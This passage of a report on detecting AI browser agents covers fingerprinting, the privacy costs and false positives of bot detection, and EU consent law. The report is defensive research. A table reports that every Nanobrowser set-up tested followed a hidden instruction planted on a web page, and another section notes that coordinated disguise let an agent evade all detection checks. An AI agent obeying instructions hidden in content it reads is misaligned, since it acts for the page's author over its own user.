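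Several signals are often wrong at once because one cause can affect them all. For example, a person's remote desktop can show several signs of a server, and a slow connection to it may make their mouse movements look jerky. Similarly, the handshake, device attributes and IP address all miss local agents.

Flagging a visitor when any one signal fires catches more agents but also causes more false alarms. Nilforushan and colleagues combined three detectors this way. In tests with unfamiliar agents and people's devices, the combination flagged between 3.2% and 7.9% of human visits, far above the 1% assumed here.

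### How quickly the signals change

Browsers and agents change often enough that training data goes out of date. During four weeks of tests, Fayolle and colleagues recorded ten browser builds from Browser Use, while Skyvern moved from Edge 143 to Edge 144. In *FP-Agent*, ChatGPT agent had seven browser fingerprints, which Wang and colleagues attribute to changes in OpenAI's software.

Kang and colleagues tested the same agents twice in 2026, apart from OpenAI's change from Operator to ChatGPT agent, and several identifying traits changed between the rounds:

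- Skyvern had the longest mouse movements in the June results and the shortest in the November results.
- Skyvern's usual HTTP/2 priority weight rose from 110 to 256.
- The test for odd Sec-Fetch headers flagged 41% of requests from OpenAI's agent in June, but none in November.

New agent versions, new models or changes to the researchers' set-up could explain these differences. Whatever the cause, a classifier that relied on any of these traits in June would have made mistakes in November. Kang and colleagues could have measured how many by training a classifier on the first round and testing it on the second, but they didn't.

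New agents are a bigger problem than new versions. A closed-world classifier has to assign every visitor to one of the classes it was trained on, so it will label an unfamiliar agent as either a different agent or a person. Abu-Fadel reports that Meta's Muse made 19.5 million requests on DataDome's network in its first nine days. That was a third of all the agentic-browser requests DataDome counted that September, and a classifier trained in August would have had no examples of Muse.

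An unknown agent can still look automated. In a sample of Muse's requests, 99.3% came from cloud or content-delivery infrastructure, which is unusual for a consumer. Wang and colleagues also suggest that some differences between agents and people may apply to agents they didn't study, since all seven they tested jumped straight to the places they clicked. This seems plausible for recognising automation, but it wouldn't help a site identify the product.

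### Would operators bother to adapt?

Operators can also change their agents to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues found that the products they tested didn't evade detection by default, so the published scores mostly apply to agents that aren't trying to hide. Nilforushan and colleagues report that an agent was still detectable when they changed only its browser or only its behaviour, but changing both in a coordinated way got it past every check they ran. That result comes from 12 visits, so the true detection rate could still be as high as 22%.

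The main counterargument is that keeping every layer consistent takes a lot of work. Kang and colleagues judge the TLS and HTTP/2 layer hardest to imitate, then behaviour, then headers and timing. They put TLS and HTTP/2 first because imitating them means changing the browser's network code. An operator who changes only some layers may create contradictions between them. But Kang and colleagues didn't test any of this against a real opponent. Existing libraries already copy TLS handshakes, so the ranking is probably wrong about the handshake.

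Fayolle and colleagues add that agents cost more to run than simple scrapers, which limits large-scale use to well-funded operators. That limit is weakening. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agent set-ups complete an online survey. Browser Use cost about five cents per survey, and three set-ups with downloadable models cost only the electricity. Once one developer has built a well-disguised agent, others may be able to reuse it without paying to develop their own. Cost will probably deter casual operators for longer than it deters organised ones.

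Many operators don't hide their bots. In DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), simple, undisguised bots accounted for 49% of a sample of bad bot traffic. The true share is probably lower, because the sample includes only bots that DataDome caught.

### What happened on real websites

In June 2026, DataDome also tested how websites respond to bots by sending ten kinds of bot to the home pages of 21,491 heavily visited sites in 15 industries. Rijo reports that 65.3% of the sites stopped none of the bots and 2.4% stopped all ten. According to DataDome, 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser. In a separate test described in DataDome's *agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026), 79.7% of roughly 700,000 sites admitted a client with a false ChatGPT-style user-agent string.

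DataDome sells bot protection, and nobody has independently audited these figures. The home-page test also measures only blocking, so it would miss a shop that leaves its home page open but protects its login page, or one that recognises a bot and admits it on purpose. The share of sites that stopped every bot in the test fell from 2.8% in 2025 to 2.4%, but DataDome had added new types of bot, so the drop isn't good evidence that defences got worse.

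*Detecting Bot Detection*, an independent study, measured a 15% block rate for headless Chromium. DataDome found that about 35% of sites stopped at least one of ten bots. These results are compatible because each site in DataDome's test had ten chances to block something. Blocking was most common on sites that used Cloudflare (37%) or Akamai (26%), so a bot's success depends partly on which company delivers the site. Far more sites checked for automation than blocked anything, so some may detect bots without visibly reacting.

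Rilla and colleagues tested individual defences more closely in January and February 2026, with 40 runs for each set-up. Cloudflare's check caught none of the 360 runs, and results for the other defences depended heavily on the agent. Nanobrowser, in the table, is an open-source Chrome extension that lets a language model control the browser.

| Set-up | Caught by reCAPTCHA v3 | Caught by a log of paste attempts | Caught by one hidden instruction |
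|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Manus | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT agent | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Comet | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nanobrowser, two commercial models | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nanobrowser, three downloadable models | 8–30% | 0% | 100% |

The harness explains the agents' responses to the hidden instruction better than the difference between open and commercial agents, which Rilla and colleagues emphasise. All five Nanobrowser set-ups followed the instruction, whichever model they used.

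Fayolle and colleagues also tested reCAPTCHA v3 during some of the same weeks, but ChatGPT agent and the ordinary modes of Browser Use passed it on their site. They counted a success if either of two prompts worked, and the two groups may also have used different score thresholds, network routes or agent settings. A detector's result on one site may therefore not hold on another, even for the same agent in the same month.

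DataDome's home-page test and *Detecting Bot Detection* used only automated visitors, so neither shows how often the same defences stop people.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing evaluation would separate the agent from its machine and include visitors the classifier doesn't know:

1. **Use many devices for each agent.** Volunteers would do the same tasks by hand and with an agent on their own computers. The classifier then couldn't succeed by recognising the computer. Cloud agents would need repeated sessions over several weeks, since their providers choose the machines.
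2. **Split the data by device and by person.** All visits from one laptop or one volunteer would go into either the training data or the test data.
3. **Hold out later versions.** Researchers would fix the classifier and its threshold, then test it on new browser and agent releases after one, three and six months.
4. **Leave out whole products.** The classifier would need an "unknown" answer, and the results would show how often it mistook a new agent for a person or for another company's product.
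5. **Test enough people.** No errors among 3,000 independent volunteers would put the highest plausible false positive rate at about 0.1%. On the example site with 0.2% agents, a detector with that rate and 95% detection would be right in about two-thirds of its flags. The volunteers should include people with unusual browsers, older devices and company networks.

The same classifier would also need a trial on live traffic, where it is harder to know which visits come from agents. Researchers could use signed visits as known examples of agents if they hid the signature from the classifier. But most agents that sign their requests are cloud products, so the trial would also need volunteers who agree to record when a local agent is acting for them.

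## What does detecting agents cost ordinary users?

A site has to examine every visitor to find the agents. If agents that operate a browser make about one request in 6,000, nearly all the data the site collects describes people. That data may let a company recognise someone's device later, and a detection error may block a real customer.

### Bits and anonymity sets

Data collected to detect agents can often single out a person's device too, because detectors and trackers read the same attributes. A detector looks for a trait that every copy of an agent has and hardly any other browser has, such as Skyvern's combination of Edge, Linux and 32 cores, while a tracker looks for a combination of traits that only one device has.

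Eckersley, in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), measured this risk in bits. If a share P of browsers has a certain value, seeing that value provides `−log2(P)` bits of information, known as its surprisal. Each bit halves the number of browsers that still match, and those browsers form the anonymity set. Suppose a site has 1,024 visitors:

| What the site learns about one visitor | Anonymity set | Total bits |
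|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,024 | 0 |
| The browser runs on macOS | 256 | 2 |
| The graphics chip is an Apple M2 | 64 | 4 |
| The screen has an unusual size | 8 | 7 |
| The preferred languages are English, then Welsh | 1 | 10 |

Once a fingerprint reaches ten bits, it is unique on this site. The surprisals of two attributes can be added only if the attributes are independent. If only Macs report an M2, a site that read the chip first would get four bits from that alone, and learning that the system was macOS would add nothing.

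Entropy is the average surprisal across all visitors. If half of them use Windows (1 bit), a quarter macOS and a quarter Android (2 bits each), the entropy of the operating system is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. A person with a rare system reveals much more than this average. It takes about 33 bits to single out one person among eight billion.

### Why the uniqueness studies disagree

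Four large studies measured how many browsers had a fingerprint that was unique in the data. Eckersley used Panopticlick, a site where people could test their own browsers. *Beauty and the Beast* (Laperdrix, Rudametkin and Baudry, 2016) used a similar site, AmIUnique. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) collected fingerprints on the weather and politics pages of a popular French website. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) analysed the browsers of people who had taken a paid survey in the United States.

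| Source of the browsers | Collected | Browsers | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick | January–February 2010 | 470,161 | 83.6% |
| AmIUnique | November 2014–February 2015 | 118,934 | 89.4% |
| French website | December 2016–June 2017 | 2,067,942 | 33.6% |
| US survey | December 2023 | 8,400 | 60.2% |

Sample size explains part of the difference, because a browser is more likely to have a match in a larger sample. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew samples the size of AmIUnique's from their own data, the share of unique desktop browsers rose from 35.7% to 56%. AmIUnique's figure for desktops was about 90%, so sample size accounts for less than half of the gap. Sample size also limits entropy. A sample of 8,400 browsers can't have more than 13.0 bits, and Berke and colleagues measured 12.1.

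The audiences differed too. Panopticlick and AmIUnique attracted people interested in privacy, who tend to have unusual setups. Linux ran on 17% of AmIUnique's desktop computers but under 1% of those in the French data. About 98% of the French site's visitors shared a time zone, and nearly as many had French as their first language. Neither attribute did much to tell those visitors apart, though both would be more useful to an international shop.

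Browser changes can also affect how identifiable users are. In the French data, the installed plugin list was the most identifying attribute on desktops. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues treated all desktop plugin lists as identical, the share of desktop browsers with a unique fingerprint fell to 16.5%. Chrome and some other browsers have since stopped reporting real plugin lists. In the US survey, the graphics hardware name was the most informative of the 13 attributes, at 6.8 bits.

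The French study may also have underestimated uniqueness because it relied on a six-month cookie to avoid counting a browser twice. If someone deleted the cookie and came back with the same fingerprint, the study would have counted a second browser and treated a unique fingerprint as shared. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) cites research in which just over 30% of cookies were gone within a month, so this could have lowered the measured uniqueness noticeably.

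Gómez-Boix and colleagues found that one in three browsers had a unique fingerprint, so their conclusion that a fingerprint is very unlikely to be unique on a large commercial site seems too strong. Their fingerprints also had only 17 attributes. Crichton and colleagues report that in later studies, which used far more attributes, 81% to 96% of fingerprints were unique. Commercial detection services collect many more than 17 attributes, so the later results are probably closer to what those services can do.

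A common fingerprint can easily become rare. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took fingerprints that more than 50 browsers shared and changed one value, for example by adding Spanish to the preferred languages. More than 85% of the desktop fingerprints became unique.

### Which people stand out most

Berke and colleagues compared demographic groups by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,800 people, with equal numbers from each group.

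| Characteristic | Least identifiable group | Most identifiable group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–24: 75.1% unique | 65 or older: 84.5% |
| Household income | $150,000 or more: 72.6% | Under $25,000: 82.6% |
| Gender | Women: 73.5% | Men: 82.1% |

These figures are higher than the overall 60.2% because the samples were smaller. The data included only 345 people aged 65 or older. But the share of unique fingerprints rose from each of the six age groups to the next and fell from each of the six income groups to the next, which is better evidence than a difference between only the highest and lowest groups.

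People with low incomes were more likely to have a unique user-agent string or graphics name. One likely reason is that cheap and old devices come in many models, while a few expensive phones and laptops sell in huge numbers.

Browser attributes can also hint at a person's demographics. Hispanic participants made up 11% of the sample but more than 45% of the people whose language settings included US Spanish. A simple classifier could predict gender, age, race and income slightly to moderately better than chance (AUROC 0.52 to 0.70). That could help an advertiser show different offers to different groups, though it isn't accurate enough to reveal much about any one visitor.

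### Following a device as it changes

A unique fingerprint is useful for tracking only if a company can still recognise it after the browser changes. *FP-Stalker* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,905 browsers over two years. In the median browser, the user-agent string changed after about 40 days and the canvas output after 290 days, but the screen resolution never changed.

The simpler version of their program works like this:

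1. It discards stored fingerprints with a different operating system, platform or browser family, or with a newer browser version than the visitor's.
2. It requires some attributes, such as the canvas output, to match exactly, and others, such as the user-agent string, to be very similar.
3. It allows no more than two changes in total.
4. It links the visitor to the best match, or creates a new identifier if no stored fingerprint fits or too many do.

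A more accurate version uses the strict rules to narrow the candidates, then uses a classifier to estimate the chance that two fingerprints came from the same browser. *FP-Stalker* could follow browsers for 54 days on average, and 26% of them for more than 100 days. But its dataset had only 1,905 browsers, so it rarely had to distinguish near-identical devices. Crichton and colleagues cite later research in which such methods performed poorly on larger populations.

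Commercial services can also use cookies and IP addresses to recognise a browser whose fingerprint has changed. When Luo and colleagues tested Fingerprint's service, 13 of 26 single-attribute changes altered a simple fingerprint hash but left the service's visitor ID unchanged. When they kept two of the service's cookies, it returned the same ID even after they changed the browser, operating system and IP address together. It also recognised a browser that had switched to private mode. They made each pair of visits in quick succession, so these tests don't show how long the service can follow someone who clears their cookies.

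### Recognising people by the sites they visit

People also keep their browsing habits when their device fingerprint changes. Crichton and colleagues tried to identify people from the websites they visited, using records from about 150,000 daily users over two years. They counted each person's visits to 10,000 popular sites and trained a neural network to match later browsing sessions to earlier ones.

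After a person's cookie or other identifier changed, Crichton and colleagues' method removed 78% to 85% of their anonymity, on average, within 60 seconds of browsing. In a group of 25,000 users, an 80% loss still leaves about 5,000 candidates. With 10 to 15 days of browsing after the change, the method identified the right person in 71.5% of cases. Crichton and colleagues estimate that combining browsing history with browser attributes could reach an F1 score of 0.869 among 100,000 users, but they calculated that figure by combining their results with another study's, and nobody has tested the combined method.

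An advertising network or internet provider can do this, and so could a bot-detection company whose script runs on enough sites. A single shop can't because it sees only its own pages. Agent detectors also record typing, scrolling and pointer movement, and Crichton and colleagues expect this data would make people easier to identify.

### Do companies use security data for tracking?

That study reused data from a security product to research how to track people. The records came from a browser toolbar that a Japanese security company provided to protect its customers. The customers had, however, agreed to let the company collect their browsing data for research, and the researchers masked the site names.

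Fingerprinting scripts alone don't prove that a site tracks people, because banks and shops also use them to stop fraud. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (Liu, Dani and colleagues, 2024) looked for direct evidence of tracking in online advertising. An automated Firefox browser visited sites about computers to build an interest profile. It then visited sites that auction advertising space, where the researchers recorded the bids and the chains of requests between advertising companies. If companies recognised the browser by its fingerprint, a false fingerprint should change both the bids and the request chains.

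| Fingerprint | Cookies | Request chains | Chains that shared data | Median bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Kept | 36,446 | 888 | 0.25 |
| Real, repeated | Kept | 37,929 | 895 | 0.23 |
| False | Kept | 6,345 | 421 | 0.19 |
| First fingerprint in second experiment | Removed | 9,796 | 624 | 0.19 |
| Second fingerprint in second experiment | Removed | 9,606 | 632 | 0.13 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that advertisers use fingerprints to track people. When they changed the fingerprint but kept the cookies, the number of request chains fell sharply, which shows that the advertising system reacts to the change. But the number barely changed when they removed the cookies, which is when fingerprints should matter most.

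Another possible explanation is that the forgery itself reduced the traffic in the second experiment, perhaps because advertising companies took the altered browser for a bot. Liu and colleagues write that they fabricated both fingerprints in that experiment, although their tables label one of them "true". Another run in the experiment kept its cookies and produced only 11,242 chains, compared with 36,000 or more in the runs with a real fingerprint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have detected their crawler. The bids are mixed evidence too, since the median fell with the false fingerprint but the average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6.

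Research on deleted cookies provides somewhat better evidence of tracking. Crichton and colleagues cite a study in which 3.8% of the top 30,000 websites used fingerprinting to restore deleted cookies. Liu and colleagues found 378 possible cases of the same practice but couldn't confirm any by hand, so the 3.8% may include false matches.

Bot-detection companies have data that would be useful for tracking. Luo and colleagues examined eight popular fingerprinting services. Six sent detailed browser attributes to their own servers, and five of those six mainly sell security. Akamai's script, for example, runs on the sites of Walmart and Costco. The other two calculated an ID in the visitor's browser, which reveals less to the company.

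Fingerprint was the only popular service in the study that advertised both recognising anonymous visitors and detecting bots. It sets two cookies that last for a year. Luo and colleagues say the cookies' settings allow the company to recognise a person across its customers' sites. This seems right for one cookie, if the browser accepts third-party cookies. The other has a stricter setting that normally stops the browser from sending it to a script embedded on another site.

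Safari limits cookies of this kind to one week, but Fingerprint offers its customers ways around the limit, such as routing its service through Cloudflare.

These findings show what the companies could do with the data, but not that any of them passes bot-detection data to advertisers. A cookie's lifetime is also weak evidence of how long a company keeps its own records. Visitors can't easily check either point because, as Eckersley noted, fingerprinting needn't leave anything on their computers for an investigator to find.

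### Why privacy defences can look like bots

Browsers defend against fingerprinting in two ways. Firefox's strongest setting, resistFingerprinting, and Tor Browser make many users' browsers report the same values. Firefox's Strict mode and Brave add random changes to some values, and Strict mode also standardises fonts and some calculations. In 2023, Apple announced further fingerprinting protection for Safari's private mode.

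Luo and colleagues tested whether Fingerprint's service could recognise a returning browser with each defence turned on and no cookies.

| Defence | Recognised on the same IP address? | Recognised through a VPN? |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox Strict mode | Yes | No |
| Firefox resistFingerprinting | No | No |
| Brave | Yes | No |
| Tor Browser | No | No |
| Extensions that alter only canvas output | Yes | No |
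| Extensions that alter only fonts, audio or WebGL | Yes | Yes |
| Extensions that switch to another browser or system name | No, but reported as tampering | No, but reported as tampering |

All of these defences worked against the free version of the company's software, which only calculates a hash. The paid service handles small changes much better, so a test page that shows a new hash can give users false confidence.

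The defences that worked best against tracking can cause users the most trouble with bot detectors. Tests by Venugopalan and colleagues showed that detectors can flag many requests from Tor Browser and Brave. The company Fingerprint tells its customers when a visitor uses Brave's privacy settings, private mode or a VPN. A site can then treat such visitors more strictly, even if nothing else about them looks suspicious.

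A privacy tool that few people use can also make its users easier to identify, as Canvas Defender did. Eckersley noticed the problem in 2010, when 378 browsers in his data identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash, which iPhones didn't support. *FP-TESTER* (2018) describes a toolkit that helps developers find such side effects in their extensions.

A site can block all Tor Browser users but can't easily tell them apart, whereas it may both block and identify someone who installs an obscure extension.

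### Who gets blocked by mistake

The detectors tested by Venugopalan and colleagues and by Nilforushan and colleagues wrongly flagged roughly 3% to 8% of human traffic, though both tests used small groups of people. Suppose a site has 100,000 human visits a day and wrongly flags 3% of them. If each flagged visitor spends 30 seconds on a CAPTCHA, they lose a combined 25 hours a day.

These errors aren't spread evenly across users. A browser's attributes usually stay the same between visits, so a person who fails a check today will probably fail it again tomorrow. An average error rate of 3% could mean that most people never see a warning while a few see one on almost every visit.

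Detection may wrongly flag people with rare devices. The company Fingerprint uses a statistical model to calculate a tampering score, which measures how improbable a browser's fingerprint is. Berke and colleagues found that older people and people with low incomes more often have unusual fingerprints. If the model treats unusual fingerprints as improbable, these groups will be flagged more often, though neither source tested this.

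Other people fail checks for more specific reasons:

- **Old devices.** Some phones can't install a current browser. A rule that treats outdated versions as suspicious will catch their owners along with the bots.
- **VPNs.** A VPN user shares an IP address with strangers, some of whom may run bots. The address may also be in a different time zone from the one the browser reports.
- **Workplaces.** Company firewalls and remote desktops can cause the false alarms described earlier.

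Behavioural detectors raise a different problem for people who use assistive technology, because their input can look much like an agent's:

| How a person controls the computer | What a page may record | Similar agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation software | A whole sentence appears at once | Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome insert text by program |
| Screen reader and keyboard | Clicks without pointer movement | Browser Use didn't move the mouse in one study |
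| Eye tracker or voice commands | The pointer jumps to a button | All seven agents in *FP-Agent* jumped to their targets |
| Switch that selects items as the computer highlights them | Actions at regular intervals | Some agents type with very even gaps |

The record depends on the software, so not everyone who uses these tools would look like an agent. The 2026 agent studies tested too few people to show how often users are mistaken for agents. A CAPTCHA is a poor backup, because a person who can't see a visual puzzle or drag an object may not be able to complete it.

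Some disabled people may use an AI agent because ordinary websites are hard for them to operate. Even if a detector correctly identifies the agent, blocking it could stop the person from using the site.

A site can even confuse one visitor with another. Luo and colleagues generated 2,000 distinct, realistic fingerprints and submitted them to Fingerprint's service. About a third of the Mac fingerprints and a quarter of the Windows ones shared a visitor ID with at least one other. If a site banned such an ID after a fraud attempt, it might also ban an innocent person with a similar computer. The rate is probably lower on real traffic because the service also uses IP addresses and cookies, which differ between customers.

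### The case for site operators

Site operators have good reasons to accept some of these drawbacks. Attacks with stolen passwords, like the one on the online marketplace, can cause losses for customers. A bank can use a fingerprint to notice a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer and ask for further proof of identity before it allows a transfer. The same check helps customers on their usual devices, because the bank has less reason to interrupt them.

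Software Engineering Daily's *Fraud Prevention in the Age of AI Agents* (2026), a podcast episode sponsored by Fingerprint, argues that the alternatives to fingerprinting also have drawbacks, since fraudsters can delete cookies, and IP blocks and CAPTCHAs frustrate customers while doing little to stop a determined attacker. Fingerprint has an interest in this argument, but the tests by Rilla and colleagues support part of it, because Cloudflare's check and reCAPTCHA missed many of their agents.

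Fingerprinting can also help against scraping and heavy server load. Suppose a scraper uses 10,000 IP addresses and requests 20 pages an hour from each. No single address looks unusual, but the site has to serve 200,000 extra pages an hour. If all the requests have the same rare handshake and browser attributes, the site can group them and slow them down together without knowing who sent them.

Limiting traffic by fingerprint works less well when the scraper's fingerprint is a common one. The largest group of identical mobile fingerprints in the French study had 13,241 members. If a scraper copied that fingerprint, a limit on the whole group would also slow down thousands of people who own the same phone model.

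## Can a site identify agents lawfully and with less data about people?

A site in the European Union usually needs a visitor's consent before it reads information from their device. Consent is a poor basis for detecting bots, because an attacker can refuse it. A site that wants to detect agents therefore needs either an exemption from the consent rule or a method that doesn't read information from the device.

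### When reading a device requires consent

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie rule, covers both storing information on a device and reading information already there. Its two exemptions are for access that serves only to transmit a communication and access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user explicitly requested.

Guidelines 2/2023, from the board of EU privacy regulators (EDPB, 2024), explain which techniques the rule covers. They build on a 2014 opinion that had already applied the rule to device fingerprinting. According to Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent* (2023), which describes the draft, the guidelines also cover some tracking by IP address and some processing on the device if information then leaves it. So a script that compares a browser's attributes locally and reports only whether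 they match may still need consent or an exemption.

The cookie rule applies less clearly to handshakes and headers, because browsers send them without being prompted by a script. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) criticises the board's very wide reading of "storage", "information" and "access". The final text changed little, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024). The criticism has merit for the handshake, since a server must read it to open an encrypted connection. Keeping the handshake data to recognise the visitor later is a separate use and is harder to defend.

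The directive protects users' equipment, so it may not protect a cloud agent's server. This hardly helps a site, because it must also examine people's devices to find out which visitors are agents.

### Security and fraud prevention

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies separately to any personal data the site collects. A fingerprint that singles out a device is usually personal data, even if the site doesn't know the owner's name. A site can often rely on legitimate interest if its purpose is genuine, it needs the data for that purpose, and the visitor's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples. But a legitimate interest doesn't satisfy Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, so a bank that uses fingerprints to prevent fraud still needs consent or an exemption to collect them.

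In 2012, the EDPB's predecessor exempted cookies that detect repeated failed logins, because they protect a service the user asked for. It didn't extend the exemption to cookies that secure services the user hadn't requested. By the same reasoning, a script that protects a sign-in page has a good claim to the exemption, while one that checks for scrapers on every page has a weaker claim, because the page would load without it. A publisher could reply that nobody can read the page if bots overload the server, but the strength of that argument is still disputed.

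Sharing data between sites is harder to justify. SiliconANGLE reports that the company Fingerprint identifies more than a billion devices a month and has over 6,000 customers. Recognising a device previously seen at another shop may help catch fraud, but that is hard to call strictly necessary for completing one order.

### What the EU may change

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would replace the two exemptions with a list of six, including one for technical security, according to *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (Rijo, 2026).

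The access would have to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" the listed purpose. The European Commission had proposed only that it be necessary. Under the stricter wording, a security company would struggle to justify collecting 100 attributes if 28 were enough, as they were for Browser Polygraph. The exemption would cover later processing only if it served the same purpose, so a company couldn't rely on it to reuse security data for advertising.

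It is unclear whether fraud prevention will have its own exemption. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, explained the security exemption in terms of software updates, which helps little if a site runs a detection script. In June, a revised draft added a separate exemption for preventing fraud, with safeguards, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Rijo's list of the six purposes in the October text does not include fraud as a separate entry. Sites might still be able to rely on the entries for security or requested services, but negotiators could avoid years of argument by naming fraud detection in the text.

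Campaign groups object to broad or unclear exemptions. Check My Ads (2026) argues that any access without consent must stay narrow and technically limited. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) criticises the Commission's original proposal for poorly designed exemptions and overlapping sets of rules. The governments' version should reduce that overlap, because it keeps the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive instead of moving part of it into the GDPR.

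None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had no position in late October, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Governments also want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so companies shouldn't expect device fingerprints to fall outside the law.

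### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has its own version of the cookie rule. In December 2024, Google announced that from 16 February 2025 it would stop prohibiting companies that use its advertising products from fingerprinting. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called the decision irresponsible and said that fingerprinting requires consent, according to DLA Piper's *Google's U-turn on device fingerprinting* (2025). In *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting*, Almond (2024) says the regulator does not consider fingerprinting a fair way to track people because it reduces their choice and control.

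That response concerned advertising. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made the UK's position on fraud clearer than the EU's. It lists preventing or detecting fraud in connection with a requested service among the uses that can count as strictly necessary.

US state privacy laws mostly let a company collect device data without asking first. California treats persistent device identifiers as personal information and lets people opt out of having them sold or shared for advertising. Security is a permitted business purpose under its law, but the data use must be proportionate. The law counts typing rhythms as biometric information if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to establish someone's identity. Typing data used only to separate agents from people should fall outside that definition, but typing data that a bank uses to recognise customers probably would not. Plaintiffs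 have also used California's older wiretapping law against sites that collect device data, with mixed results.

### Collecting less

A site can reduce the data it collects in several ways, and can combine them.

| Design | What the site learns | What it can recognise | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network signals only | IP address, handshake and headers | Simple bots and some cloud agents | Agents in an ordinary browser pass, and an IP address can point to a household |
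| Coarse browser class | Whether the browser fits its claimed name | Clients with a false browser name | Agents with a matching browser pass |
| Checks only at sign-in and payment | The same facts about far fewer people | Agents that reach those steps | Scrapers that only read pages pass |
| Short retention, no sharing | Recent visits to one site | Bursts of similar visits | Slow attacks, or attacks spread over many sites, may pass |
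| Proof of work | That the client completed a calculation | No particular visitor | Agents can do the calculation, and old phones do it slowly |

A coarse class protects people because it contains little information. If a site stores only "consistent", "contradictory" or "uncertain", the result carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. Singling out one browser among a million takes about 20 bits. This protection is lost if the site stores the result with the full fingerprint.

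Deleting data quickly may reduce detection only slightly. In the study of half a million purchased visits, comparing visits over time improved detection by only about one percentage point. Deletion does more harm to the detection of password attacks that continue for weeks, but a site can count failed logins on each account instead of following devices.

When a site limits its own use of visitor data, the companies it uses aren't bound by the same limits. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. A provider that widely used could link visits across many sites even if each site deleted its logs, so a site's contract with its provider matters as much as its own settings.

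A site can require proof of work without identifying the visitor. Anubis makes the browser search for an input whose SHA-256 hash starts with a certain number of zeros. If the hash must start with four hexadecimal zeros, the browser needs 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. A laptop that makes 500,000 attempts a second finishes in 0.13 seconds, while an old phone that makes 50,000 takes 1.3 seconds. The time adds up for a scraper that repeats the search for millions of pages, but barely affects an agent buying one pair of shoes. As Fayolle and colleagues point out, a bot can also send the puzzle to another server, and the Anubis documentation recommends adding stronger methods such as fingerprinting. In their tests, none of the agents failed Anubis when it was used alone.

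### How a Private Access Token works

Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 to let people skip CAPTCHAs. The tokens use Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards for proving that a trusted party has checked a client without revealing which client it was. An attester (here Apple) checks the visitor's device, and an issuer (such as Cloudflare) signs the token that the device gives to the site.

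1. The site sends the browser a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The device creates a random token tied to the challenge and disguises it with a second random number. This is called blinding.
3. The attester confirms that the device is genuine and passes the blinded token to the issuer. It doesn't tell the issuer whose device it is.
4. The issuer signs the blinded token and returns it.
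5. The device removes the blinding and sends the site the token with its signature.
6. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key and rejects any token it has already seen.

The blinding works because RSA signatures can be multiplied. Suppose the issuer's public key is the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and its private exponent is 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long. The device wants a signature on the number 4 and chooses 7 as its blinding number.

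- The device calculates 4 × 7³ = 1,372, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 19.
- The issuer calculates the remainder of 19⁷ divided by 33, which is 13, and returns it.
- The device looks for the number that gives a remainder of 13 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 33. That number is 16, the signature on 4.
- The site calculates 16³ = 4,096. The remainder is 4, so the signature is valid.

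The issuer saw only 19 and 13, and the site sees only 4 and 16. Even if they compare records, they can't match the two pairs, because the issuer's pair could have come from any other token with a different blinding number. An issuer could still link tokens to people by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so devices need a way to check that everyone receives the same key.

A token shows that an accepted device took part, but not that a person is operating it. A local agent working in Safari on its user's Mac could get one as easily as the user. Neither a cloud agent on a Linux server nor a person with a Linux laptop could get a token from Apple. A site can use tokens to spare some visitors a CAPTCHA, but it shouldn't treat a missing token as evidence of an agent.

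### Anonymous credentials for agents

A site may not mind agents if each user's agent stays within reasonable limits. In October 2025, Cloudflare described how anonymous credentials could enforce such limits without identifying the user. One of its examples, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, replaces a supply of single-use tokens with one credential that the agent can use a fixed number of times. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, it would work like this:

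1. The issuer checks the user's account once and gives the agent a credential containing a secret that the issuer can't see.
2. For each request, the agent picks an unused number from 1 to 20. It calculates a tag from that number, the secret, the site and the hour.
3. The agent sends the tag and a mathematical proof that it came from a valid credential and an allowed number. The proof doesn't reveal the secret.
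4. The site accepts the request if the tag is new. On the 21st request, the agent has to reuse a number, which produces a tag the site has already seen.

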